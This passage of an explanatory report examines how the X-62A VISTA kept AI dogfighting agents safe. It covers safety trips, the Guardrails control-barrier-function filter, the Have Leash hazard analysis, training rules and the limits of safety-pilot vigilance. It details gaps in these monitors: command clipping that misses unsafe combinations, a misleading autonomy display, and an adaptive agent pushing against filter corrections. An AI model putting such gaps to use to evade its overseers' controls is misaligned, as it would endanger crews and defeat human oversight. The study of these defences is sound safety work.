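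The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a good example of switching. Singletary and colleagues explain that it monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and when it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, and pilots under high g can lose consciousness or become disoriented. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one case in which the system saved a pilot who had lost consciousness.

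A safety trip alone would not have been enough for that pilot, because it relies on a conscious human to finish the recovery. A g limit on VISTA therefore protects both the airframe and the person who has to take over.

For automatic recovery, engineers must show that the recovery manoeuvre is safe. Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement from the development of the ground collision system that an automatic recovery must not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. The designers of a trip need only show that it disconnects reliably and leaves the aircraft flyable, but a trip also requires a trained pilot on board with enough time to act.

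Filtering interrupts the agent least, and VISTA flew a filter of this kind in 2024, with a human pilot giving the commands.

### Room to recover

A limit protects the crew only if they can still avoid the danger after reaching it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that are exactly at their minimum safe separation, and so haven't broken the rule, but are closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor has to act earlier, and how much earlier depends on the aircraft's speed, how hard it can turn and how long the response takes.

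A dive shows the sizes involved. The numbers below are an illustration and not VISTA settings. Suppose the jet is flying at 700 feet per second (about 415 knots), with its wings level and its nose 60 degrees below the horizon, and that the pilot pulls out at a steady 5 g. In the simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used, the nose rises at a rate of

(g/V)(n − cos θ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), n is the load factor in g and θ is the angle between the flight path and the horizon. Dividing the speed by this rate gives the radius of the curve that the aircraft follows. Near the bottom of the pull-out, cos θ is close to 1, so the radius R is approximately

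R = V² / (g(n − 1)) = 700² / (32.2 × 4) ≈ 3,800 feet

If the aircraft follows a circle of that radius from 60 degrees nose-down to level flight, it loses

R(1 − cos 60°) ≈ 1,900 feet

The true curve is slightly tighter at the start, when gravity opposes the pull less, and allowing for this reduces the altitude loss to about 1,800 feet. The simple estimate therefore slightly overstates the altitude lost in the turn itself. But it leaves out other losses, because it assumes that the jet's wings are already level, that it reaches 5 g instantly and that it gains no speed in the dive.

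Delay matters a great deal. Before the pull begins, the aircraft descends at 700 × sin 60°, or about 600 feet per second:

| Time between the limit and the start of the pull | Approximate height lost |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,900 feet |
| 1 second | 2,500 feet |
| 2 seconds | 3,100 feet |
| 3 seconds | 3,700 feet |

A pilot who has to recognise the trip, take the stick and roll upright could easily take three seconds, and would then need almost twice the height of an immediate recovery. Speed matters even more than delay, because the radius of the pull-out grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the same 5 g pull would take under 500 feet of height.

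Engineers must set the programmed limit short of the point at which the aircraft would break or crash, to leave room for the recovery. Cotting described a trip as the result of violating a constraint, while The Air Current described it as the result of approaching a limit. Both descriptions are accurate if the constraint is the programmed limit and the limit is the aircraft's true one.

### Other aircraft and airspace boundaries

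According to Hobbs and colleagues, the VSS trips monitor only particular variables of the aircraft's own state, such as angle of attack, sideslip and velocity, and a separate system has to handle collision avoidance and airspace boundaries. Two jets in a dogfight can be on a collision course even when these measurements are normal, for example when both are flying level at an ordinary speed and 1 g. Hobbs and colleagues were planning a hypothetical formation-flying test with a neural network, but VISTA was one of the two aircraft they were considering.

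Adding a limit on the distance to the opponent would only partly solve the problem. A trip stops the agent's commands but doesn't turn the aircraft away, so the safety pilot would take over a jet still on a collision course and might not have time to turn. If the 1,200 miles per hour reported for the 2023 fights was the closing speed, or 1,760 feet per second, the jets would have closed a gap of 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds. A useful monitor would have to predict both aircraft's paths and start an avoiding manoeuvre well before they were that close.

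Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 formation-flying test called Have Raider, in which VISTA carried an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions. The team set the system to record when it would have intervened, but not to intervene, and relied mainly on the safety pilot to prevent a collision. The autonomous software in that test used conventional control methods.

For ACE, the teams added protections in software and procedure. Johns Hopkins APL built training rules into ADOM, and Shield AI describes "knock-it-off" criteria, named after the call that ends a practice fight. These included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. With that altitude floor, a pilot in the dive example who began the 60-degree pull-out three seconds late would still level off at about 6,300 feet. That is some 4,000 feet above the desert at Edwards if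 the floor refers to height above sea level.

Neither APL nor Shield AI describes these rules as disconnecting the agent automatically in flight. The rules also depended on different equipment from the trips. A g monitor can use the aircraft's own sensors, whereas a separation rule needs the other jet's position. Daigle (2024), writing for Military Embedded Systems, reports that both the X-62A and the human-flown F-16 carried position-reporting equipment from the defence company Cubic. If those reports stopped or were wrong, the agent and any software rule using the same data could have relied on an incorrect distance to the opponent. Hobbs and colleagues therefore propose that each aircraft check whether the positions it sends and receives are plausible, and that the crew have a plan for when the data fail.

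Search noted in 2025 that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries, so an agent would have had no information about a stray aircraft that was not sharing its position. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, the safety pilot would take control if another aircraft came close. That rule is sensible on a restricted test range, but it does not help show that the autonomous system could handle such an encounter by itself.

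Less is public about how ACE enforced its airspace boundaries. Airforce Technology reports that the agents stayed within real airspace limits while manoeuvring in December 2022, but it does not explain whether they had learned to do so, whether ADOM restricted them or whether the crew ended each run in time. These methods provide very different levels of assurance, because an agent that has learned to stay inside a boundary may still cross it in an unfamiliar situation, while a separate monitor can enforce the boundary whatever the agent does.

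*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of how such a monitor might work. A neural network flew a model of the X-62A derived from flight data, and a separate system changed the network's commands when needed to avoid another aircraft. The system avoided the collision even though its designers had based it on a much simpler model of flight. This result is encouraging, but it is not evidence about the protections aboard VISTA in 2023.

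### Whether the software was flight-critical

Kohler's announcement of the dogfights described the 100,000 changed lines as "flight-critical software changes" and ACE as the first use of machine learning in "flight-critical systems". Earlier documents about VISTA seem to contradict this. Thurling and Landers listed the VSS computers as "NOT safety of flight critical" and wrote that engineers could reprogram them with little paperwork and have the jet ready to fly in under an hour. Calspan's 2005 fact sheet gives the same reason for allowing quick changes without extensive verification and validation, the formal checks that software meets its specification and does its job.

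The school took advantage of the safety trips long before ACE. In Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, Cotting explains that they let students design a research control law, test it in a simulator and fly it on the same day. The normal flight test process would have taken months. The students were testing an adaptive controller, so the school was already flying software whose behaviour engineers could not fully specify beforehand.

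The two descriptions probably use "critical" in different senses. The agent was critical to the flight because it chose the manoeuvres. In safety engineering's stricter sense, software is critical if its failure could destroy the aircraft or kill someone, and VISTA's designers intended the VSS not to be critical in that sense. If the VSS failed, the aircraft was supposed to disconnect it and keep flying as an F-16.

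The teams' practice fits the older description. They changed software almost daily, which would be hard to reconcile with the verification that safety-critical flight software normally requires. The 2022 upgrade also moved VISTA from VxWorks, an operating system for computers that must respond on a strict schedule, to a Linux-based system that its developers update more often. Gray attributed the "low risk" of the test flights to the trips, not to confidence in the agents, which he called "completely unproven robots".

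But the older label, "not safety-critical", assumes that the aircraft and crew can survive any mistake the software makes. The trips gave good reason to think they could survive excessive g or a failed computer, but the trips were not built to detect a wrong turn towards an F-16 a few thousand feet away. During close passes in the dogfights, the agent's choices affected whether people lived, unless the safety pilots, the opposing pilot and the rules of the exercise left enough time to correct them.

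Whether the 100,000 lines of code were safety-critical in the strict sense also affects what a certifying authority can learn from the flights. If they were, the Air Force changed them far faster than it could have verified them by ordinary methods. If they were not, the flights are a precedent for testing unverified software behind independent protection, but not for approving a learned agent whose own correctness has to keep the aircraft safe.

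## Safety filters: correcting commands instead of disconnecting them

A safety trip works well for testing what Valpiani, in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, calls "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly", because engineers don't have to work out what the agent should have done. But a trip also ends the manoeuvre, which is bad if the aircraft is in the middle of a task and worse if nobody is on board to take over.

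A safety filter corrects the agent's commands instead of disconnecting it, so the agent can keep working close to a limit. But engineers have much more to prove, because the filter has to produce a safe command continuously.

VISTA flew with a filter of this kind, called Guardrails, in September 2024. Singletary and colleagues, who developed it, believe it was the first on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft to use control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system inside set limits.

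### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The designer of such a filter begins with a safety function, h, which is positive inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, h can be the aircraft's height above the floor. For a geofence, a software-defined boundary around the permitted airspace, h can be the distance to the boundary. If several limits apply, the designer can use the smallest of their h values.

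In its simplest form, the method then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The less margin remains, the more slowly the aircraft may use it up. If α is 0.1 per second, a jet 2,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but at 500 feet above the floor it may descend at only 50. A jet that obeys the rule gets ever closer to the floor without crossing it.

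The standard filter finds the command closest to the requested one that satisfies this condition. A request that already satisfies it goes through unchanged.

Applying this to an aircraft is harder than the altitude example suggests, because the stick controls the rate of descent only indirectly. It changes the load factor, which bends the flight path and so changes the rate of descent. The safety function therefore has to account for the aircraft's motion as well as its position. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* compares several ways of building such a function. A version based on position and velocity could avoid another aircraft but might fail at a geofence, because it did not use roll, which an aeroplane needs in order to turn.

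The mathematics in that work also puts no limit on how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre. Engineers can cap the filter's commands afterwards, but they lose the formal guarantee because a capped command may be too weak to keep the aircraft safe.

### A turn held in reserve

Guardrails deals with this using a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly within its limits. In the VISTA tests, the backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right, whichever was shorter. This keeps the aircraft inside the geofence and between the altitude floor and ceiling.

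The filter repeatedly simulates what would happen over a fixed period if the backup turn began immediately. It finds the lowest value of h during that period, then evaluates a second function at the end, which is zero or positive if the aircraft has completed the turn. The smaller of these two values is h_I. As long as h_I is not negative, the aircraft is in the safe set, the set of states from which the backup still works.

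The distinction between h and h_I matters most at speed. A jet flying straight at a geofence 1,000 feet away is still inside it, so h is positive, but no turn could keep it inside. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 700 feet per second, a turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 26,400 feet, or five miles. At 60 degrees it is about 8,800 feet. A jet heading directly for the fence needs at least that much room, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. With a gentle backup, the filter must therefore intervene miles earlier than with a steep one.

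Guardrails doesn't wait until h_I reaches zero and then switch. It blends the requested command, k_desired, with the backup command, k_backup:

k = (1 − λ) k_desired + λ k_backup

λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the limit, where the pilot or agent has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The designer sets β, which determines how near the edge the blending becomes noticeable. This filter requires much less computing than earlier filters built on backup manoeuvres because it does not calculate how h_I would respond to small changes in every part of the aircraft's state.

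Suppose that a pilot near an altitude ceiling pulls back and requests 5 g. Suppose also that the backup is a turn at 30 degrees of bank, which needs 1/cos 30°, or 1.155 g, to hold altitude. If βh_I is 0.5, then λ is 0.607 and the command becomes

0.393 × 5 + 0.607 × 1.155 ≈ 2.7 g

These numbers are illustrative and not VISTA's settings. With the same request at other distances from the edge, the result would be:

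| βh_I | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4.8 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.6 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.7 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.155 g |

The filter blends the roll-rate command in the same way, so the aircraft also begins to bank into the backup turn.

The weight depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's latest command. Near the limit, the blend therefore weakens commands to move away as well as commands to move closer, whereas the standard filter would let commands to move away through. Singletary and colleagues wanted to restrict only motion towards a limit. They came close to this in flight because λ fell quickly once the aircraft started to move away.

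### A pilot who tried to break the limits

The team flew Guardrails five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to push the aircraft past its limits.

For the g tests, the team set limits of 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more than 4 g. Guardrails clamped the load-factor command instead of blending it, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The measured load factor still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

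In the altitude test, the jet had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But as the pilot kept pushing near the floor, λ fluctuated and control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup, which made the jet bob up and down.

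The geofence test required the filter to control roll and load factor together. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but the filter, with λ close to 1, cancelled most of the command.

The last tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose down, reached the altitude floor at about the same time, and pulled up sharply. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but held the command to 4 g. Another test ran for ten minutes with repeated attempts to break the limits.

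Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. Several runs slightly exceeded the g limits, so the criteria for success evidently allowed small violations. These did little harm at 4 g, which is well below what an F-16 can withstand, but a limit set at the aircraft's breaking point would need a margin for them.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Guardrails relies on a theorem that a simplified model of an aircraft, if it starts in the safe set, will stay there whatever the pilot or agent requests. The theorem's value for the real aircraft depends on how well the model matches it.

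In the simplified model, the aircraft is a point with no angle of attack or sideslip. Its load factor follows each command with a smooth lag and never overshoots, so clamping the command should have been enough to enforce the g limits. The real jet did overshoot in flight, which means at least one assumption was wrong, though the error was small. The team could correct for it by lowering the cap or modeling the actuators better.

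The model also leaves out wind. A jet flying at 700 feet per second in a 30-degree banked turn away from a geofence takes about a minute to turn through the first 90 degrees. In that time, a 60-knot wind blowing towards the fence carries it roughly 6,000 feet closer than the model predicts. The filter can respond to the drift as it develops because it keeps recalculating from the aircraft's actual position, but an aircraft already at the edge of the safe set has no room left to correct.

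Guardrails did not control airspeed either, and in some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. A slower jet turns more tightly at a given bank angle, which helps at a geofence, but if it gets too slow, its wings cannot produce the lift the turn requires. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent this.

The backup has to work from whatever state the aircraft is in. A level turn needs more g as the bank steepens, and beyond about 75.5 degrees it needs more than the 4 g allowed in the tests, so a steeper backup could not have held altitude. The design also assumes the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. That was reasonable for these tests, but fighters often roll past 90 degrees in combat, so a filter for a dogfighting agent would need a backup that also works from those attitudes.

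If the aircraft starts outside the safe set, the formula sets λ to 1 and the backup takes over completely, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the turn will succeed.

Singletary and colleagues defend the simple model by pointing to drones, legged robots and hopping robots that stayed within their limits under filters based on even simpler models. These results are a good reason to expect the approach to work on an aircraft, but a reviewer can't use them to determine how much margin an F-16 needs in a given wind or at a given speed. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) list the evidence needed to determine that margin, which includes checks of the aircraft model against more detailed simulation, a table of the disturbances the filter must withstand, known delays in the control system, and tests of unusual cases. An outside reviewer of Guardrails would also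 need the exact backup controller, because the published paper gives only one that "could achieve a similar result".

The paper's discussion of limitations is mostly about performance. The filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. A sharper blending function could reduce both this restriction and the bobbing, but it would leave the pilot with less control near the limit, and the team had chosen to preserve that control.

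### From a human pilot to a learned agent

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for supervising both AI agents and people, and their formula is the same for both. But all the flights they report had a human pilot, so they did not test a filter over a learned agent.

A pilot who feels the aircraft resisting can ease off, while a trained network may keep issuing the same command or reverse it many times a second. The theorem requires that the requested command not jump abruptly when the aircraft's state changes slightly. An agent like PHANG-MAN, which switched between three networks, might not meet that condition, so engineers would have to check.

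An agent that continues to learn in flight may treat the filter's corrections as a fault in the aircraft and issue stronger commands to overcome them. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a design for drones that avoided such interactions while keeping the aircraft within its limits. The ACE agents would not have this problem because they were retrained between flights.

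Researchers have tested a neural network under a filter on real hardware, but on a much smaller scale. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes laboratory flights in which small quadrotor drones imitated spacecraft motion. On VISTA, the nearest public equivalent is HAVE HOLIDAYS, which used an outside agent and enhanced safety rules. Comparing it with Guardrails would require knowing which limits the rules enforced, how often they intervened and how often the aircraft broke a limit anyway.

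### Have Leash and the search for unsafe commands

Two years before the Guardrails flights, a team led by the Air Force Research Laboratory analysed the hazards of putting a learned agent under a filter in a full-size aircraft. In the proposed test, called Have Leash, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft, while a filter prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside a geofence. The safety trips and a safety pilot would back up the filter.

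Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. Many traditional safety analyses concentrate on parts that break. This method also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The team first listed the losses it wanted to prevent, such as injury or damage to the aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then diagrammed every command and piece of feedback passing between the people, computers and aircraft. The analysts considered how each one could be unsafe if it was sent in the wrong circumstances, not sent when needed, sent too early or late, or continued for the wrong length of time. For each failure, they wrote a scenario that could cause it and a requirement to prevent it.

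One unsafe action is for the filter to send a command that leads to a collision. This could happen if the aircraft was at an angle of attack that the filter's designers had not allowed for, so the filter must work throughout the range of flight that the safety trips permit. A simpler cause is a mismatch of units. If the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a computer that expects knots, the number will be about 1.7 times too large.

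The filter might also fail to send a needed command because no safe command exists. This could happen if someone switched the filter off and turned it back on after the aircraft had come too close to the lead. Hobbs and colleagues require the cockpit display to check for this and warn the crew before the filter restarts. If the filter cannot find a safe command in flight, it should alert the pilot. A filter fault should automatically switch control to the pilot.

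The filter must also finish each calculation with time to spare, because a correct command is useless if it arrives too late to avoid the other jet.

The planned tests would have separated the filter's performance from the network's. Some would have replaced the network with a scripted controller, and others would have compared a network trained with the filter to one trained without it. That comparison is useful because a network that always trains with a filter may never learn to keep its distance without one.

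Hobbs and colleagues called the Have Leash flight hypothetical, and no public report of it seems to exist. One of their goals was the first full-scale flight test of a filter based on control barrier functions. In 2024, Singletary and colleagues claimed what was, to their knowledge, the first flight of such a filter on a full-scale aeroplane, which also suggests that Have Leash had not flown as planned. The analysis therefore provides requirements but no evidence that a system meeting them works.

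### When safety layers conflict

Adding a filter to an aircraft that already has safety trips does not necessarily make it safer. In the Have Leash design, a trip would disconnect the network and the filter together. If the filter turned hard to avoid the lead aircraft and exceeded a g limit, the trip would cancel the turn and give the safety pilot a jet still on a collision course. Under VISTA's 2001 limits, the trip would have occurred at 6.8 g.

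Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to keep its own manoeuvres within the trip limits, but they do not specify how much margin to leave. If the margin is too small, a gust or a noisy sensor could cause a trip. If it is too large, the filter cannot turn the aircraft as hard in an emergency and must act sooner. The same problem arose in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing*, in the simulation of a neural network on a VISTA model. The designers adjusted the filter until it avoided the other aircraft without exceeding any of the monitored limits, but they had no proof that it would always do so.

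A filter can also create a hazard that it was not designed to recognise. The Have Leash filter did not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it could have steered the wingman into air that might make it lose control while avoiding a collision. Hobbs and colleagues had the safety pilot watch for this.

Similar gaps appeared in the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet flown by agents trained with reinforcement learning in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how a test squadron used the same method before the agents flew. The aircraft clipped commands that were too large and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot could also disable the agent at any time.

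The analysts found that the clipping, which resembled Guardrails' treatment of g, checked only the size of each command. It could not detect an unsafe combination of commands that were each acceptable alone. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft harder and harder without any single command being too large.

Another weakness of the automatic disabling was that its limits were hard to change, so the team could test it only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. The Guardrails team avoided this by setting an artificial floor at 18,700 feet, which would have left the pilot thousands of feet to recover after a failure.

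The remote pilot's display was also misleading because it showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who is wrong about whether the agent is flying may take over needlessly or fail to take over in time. The test team could compensate for some of these gaps with extra procedures, but Bowers and Thomas found that such fixes tended to be heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

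## Safety pilots, training rules and the build-up to close combat

VISTA's safety trips protected the jet from excessive motion, but they could not prevent a collision with the F-16 it was fighting. To avoid one, the test team relied on the pilots in both aircraft, the rules of the exercise and a gradual build-up to the riskiest manoeuvres.

### The two people aboard

According to Breaking Defense, the safety pilot in the back seat is a highly skilled F-16 instructor with special training on VISTA, and only three people held the qualification in late 2022. Anyone who passes a flight physical can sit in the front seat, which is why Kendall could ride there. Its usual occupant is a flight engineer or someone overseeing the autonomy. Defense News reported that two pilots were aboard for the September 2023 dogfights.

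Kohler writes that VISTA flies with safety pilots who have "the independent ability to disengage the AI". "Independent" probably means independent of the AI, not of each other, because Breaking Defense says the pilot in the back has the shut-off. A second pilot in front could watch the agent's displays while the safety pilot watched the other jet.

Gray told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second" before things "slowly get better". A pilot who is high up and alone has time for that, but when another fighter is coming head-on, that second may be most of the time available.

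### The rules of practice combat

Air forces already have training rules that let pilots practise dogfighting without hitting each other. A speaker in a DARPA video reported on by The War Zone said these rules "codify the airman safety and ethical norms", so they govern when a pilot may shoot as well as how low the aircraft may fly.

The U.S. Air Force issued *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), its manual for such training, two days before the first ACE campaign began. The program's announcements mention "training rules" without naming the manual, so the manual is useful for comparison but does not establish ACE's exact limits.

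| Limit | Air Force manual | ACE, according to Shield AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted manoeuvring | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation | 500 feet, or 1,000 feet for students, at night and in bad weather | 1,000 feet |

The limits Shield AI reports are stricter than those for qualified pilots flying by day. Even if its altitude floor is measured from sea level, it is about 2,700 feet higher than the manual's floor would be over Edwards. The separation matches the distance for students. That seems a sensible starting point for an unproven agent, although Shield AI does not explain the choice.

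Pilots have two calls for stopping a fight. "Knock it off" ends the whole exercise when safety is at stake, such as after a malfunction, when a stray aircraft appears or when a pilot loses track of the situation. Everyone acknowledges, stops manoeuvring, separates and moves to a safe altitude. "Terminate" stops one engagement when nobody is in danger, such as when a jet has harmlessly dropped below the minimum altitude. Shield AI lists its altitude and separation limits as "knock-it-off" criteria, so either ACE treated every breach of them as a safety matter or the company used the term loosely.

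A radio call does not stop an agent by itself. Someone has to disconnect the agent, or the software has to pass the command to it.

Johns Hopkins APL, whose ADOM software contained the training rules, says its team monitored them in the software to find problems before Kendall's flight. The War Zone describes the safety trips as including code to help avoid collisions. It may have conflated the trips with the training rules, because Hobbs and colleagues describe the trips as monitoring only the aircraft's own state. The difference affects the pilots' workload, since a person must still act on a warning from software that only monitors.

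One of the manual's rules requires attackers to stop a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if they are more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, or roughly in front of it. Heron's agent won the 2020 trials mostly by firing as the two aircraft first met. Guns in that contest reached only 3,000 feet, so the manual would have banned this tactic, and an agent trained to follow the rule would have to learn another way to win.

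Pilots also follow a convention in head-on passes, so that neither has to guess what the other will do. Each passes to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the aircraft with its nose higher tries to go above. An agent that trains against copies of itself has no particular reason to learn this convention, because two copies that both pass to the left are just as safe. The developers would have to build it in or reward it.

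The manual also requires an attacker who loses sight of the defender to turn away from the defender's last known position. The ACE agents received their opponent's position over a data link, so they would have needed an equivalent rule for losing that link.

### From simulated opponents to a real F-16

A flight-test team builds up to dangerous manoeuvres in steps, so that it finds faults where they do the least harm. Valpiani told reporters that the agents moved to live flight only after simulations showed they were routinely safe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then, developers had added rules against overloading the airframe, which the early simulations lacked. Students at the Test Pilot School played a major role in designing the tests.

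In December 2022 the opponents were simulated. In their plan for the Have Leash test, Hobbs and colleagues describe three kinds of partner aircraft: computer-generated, flown by a person in a ground simulator, and real. The two simulated kinds cost less and let engineers test components with no risk of a collision. If an agent flies through a simulated opponent, engineers can see from the data that it would have crashed.

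DARPA reported that the team varied the starting conditions, opponents and simulated weapons. These flights could show how the real jet's responses differed from the simulator's, but not how an agent would handle late or faulty position reports from a real aircraft, or a human pilot's reactions.

Just before the first flights, Cotting told Breaking Defense that a demonstration with real fighters was "still quite a ways out", but it took place about ten months later. He had also suggested flights against people in ground simulators. The official accounts of ACE mention no such step between the simulated opponents and the real F-16.

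Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said of the September 2023 flights, "We built up in safety." Officials did not explain in detail why defensive flying came first, then offensive, then nose-to-nose, but the geometry suggests possible reasons.

When the agent is defending, the human pilot is usually behind it and largely controls how fast the two jets close. The team can check the data link, and whether the agent respects the altitude floor under pressure, while the human pilot manages the distance. When the agent attacks, it controls the closing speed, so over-aggressive gun approaches like those pilots noticed in Shield AI's early test flights would show up at this stage.

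An attack from behind gives the safety pilots time to intervene. A jet flying at 600 miles per hour gains on one flying at 500 by only 100 miles per hour, so it needs about 14 seconds to close a 2,000-foot gap. In a nose-to-nose pass, the jets approach at their combined speed, which leaves much less time, so the team had good reason to save those passes for last.

The value of such a build-up depends on flying the same software throughout. ACE changed its software almost daily and carried agents from several developers, so safe defensive flying by one version is weak evidence of how a retrained version will behave in head-on passes. The team may have repeated the earlier steps after major changes, but officials have not said so. A reviewer would need a record of which steps each version had passed.

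### The last 2,000 feet

Officials gave a speed of 1,200 miles per hour for the closest passes, which makes sense only as a closing speed. Two jets flying toward each other at about 600 miles per hour each would close at 1,200, and Copp reported a speed near 600 for Kendall's flight.

The "Mach 2" figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine is almost certainly a mistake. At 20,000 feet, Mach 2 is more than 1,400 miles per hour. An F-16 can approach Mach 2 only at high altitude, and even a 5 g turn at that speed would have a radius of about five miles, far too wide for a close dogfight.

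A closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour is 1,760 feet per second. If the jets were pointing straight at each other, the time to a collision would be:

| Distance between the jets | Time to collision |
|---|---|
| 9,000 feet (the manual's limit for head-on gun attacks) | 5.1 seconds |
| 2,000 feet (the closest reported pass in 2023) | 1.1 seconds |
| 1,000 feet (the separation limit Shield AI reports) | 0.6 seconds |
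| 500 feet (the manual's normal minimum) | 0.3 seconds |

For comparison, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance*, the US civil aviation regulator's guidance to pilots, puts the average reaction time at 12.5 seconds. The jets would cover 22,000 feet in that time, or more than four miles. The 12.5 seconds start when a pilot first sees an unexpected aircraft, and five of them are spent recognising the collision course, according to *Training Tip* from AOPA, the US association for private pilots and aircraft owners. A safety pilot already watching the opponent should react much faster, but 1.1 seconds is still very little time.

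Even an excellent reaction would hardly move the aircraft. In a level turn at 5 g, a jet accelerates sideways at

a = g√(n² − 1) = 32.2 × √24 ≈ 158 feet per second squared

where n is again the load factor. If the pilot takes half a second to react and then reaches 5 g instantly, about 0.64 seconds remain, and the jet moves sideways by

½ × 158 × 0.64² ≈ 32 feet

This distance is roughly an F-16's wingspan, so the pilot might turn a direct hit into a glancing one. A real jet would do worse because it needs time to roll and build up g.

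However, the jets were probably not pointing straight at each other. If they came no closer than 2,000 feet, an agent would have had to turn towards the F-16 to hit it, and the safety pilot could have done more to prevent a collision.

Suppose that the agent wrongly turns towards the other jet at 5 g, that the opponent flies straight, and that the safety pilot disconnects the agent after t seconds. The pilot needs another second to roll the other way and then turns back at 5 g. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a reported flight. The jet moves ½at² towards the opponent during the mistake, at during the roll, and another ½at² before the pilot stops the drift. The total is approximately

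a(t² + t)

| Time before the pilot disconnects the agent | Distance moved towards the other jet | Remaining gap, from 2,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 320 feet | 1,680 feet |
| 2 seconds | 950 feet | 1,050 feet |
| 3 seconds | 1,900 feet | 100 feet |

A pilot who notices the error within two seconds keeps the jets more than 1,000 feet apart, but one more second of delay nearly causes a collision. If the planned gap were only 1,000 feet, a two-second delay would erase almost all of it. If the opponent also turned inwards, as pilots often do in a dogfight, the gap would shrink even faster.

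A wrong turn is most dangerous when it begins well before the pass. In the three-second case, the whole sequence takes seven seconds, so the turn would have to begin about 12,000 feet before the pass. If it began in the last second or two, the jets would pass each other before the agent could cross a 2,000-foot gap.

The safety pilot therefore protected the jets mainly by stopping an approach that looked wrong, several seconds before the pass. In the final second, safety depended on the distance already between the jets and on the agent continuing to fly sensibly.

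### How well a person can watch an agent

Hobbs and colleagues call the safety pilot "the last line of safety". The pilot can do things that the automatic layers cannot. The pilot can see the other jet without relying on the position reports that guide the agent, so a faulty data link that misleads the agent need not mislead the pilot. The pilot can also recognise hazards that nobody programmed the monitors to detect, such as a stray aircraft or turbulent air behind the opponent.

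These strengths depend on the pilot's attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People also watch reliable machines less closely when they have other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do a tracking task and manage fuel while an automated system monitored engine gauges. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

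ACE's test flights came closer to the favourable condition. The safety pilot's main job was to watch, each engagement was short, and the crew expected the software to make mistakes. The pilot also knew that an agent might be new that day, and so had good reason to stay suspicious. Mackworth's result is therefore a weak argument against these flights, though a long run of uneventful engagements could still dull a pilot's attention.

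The research applies more directly to how DARPA wants pilots to use such agents in service. Pilots would have to monitor the agent while managing the wider battle, much as participants in the engine-gauge experiment had to combine monitoring with other work. DARPA was studying this problem in its trust experiments. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event to measure how well pilots and agents agreed, and DARPA planned follow-up flights on the X-62A that year to calibrate the pilots' trust.

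According to The Aviationist (2026), VISTA still flies with test pilots who can disengage the agent. The F-16s converted under VENOM also have what DARPA calls a "human-on-the-loop", a person who supervises the agent and can step in. If the Air Force put such agents into many ordinary fighters, it could not give each one a dedicated, specially trained safety pilot.

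## Permission to fly: flight releases, safety reviews and risk ratings

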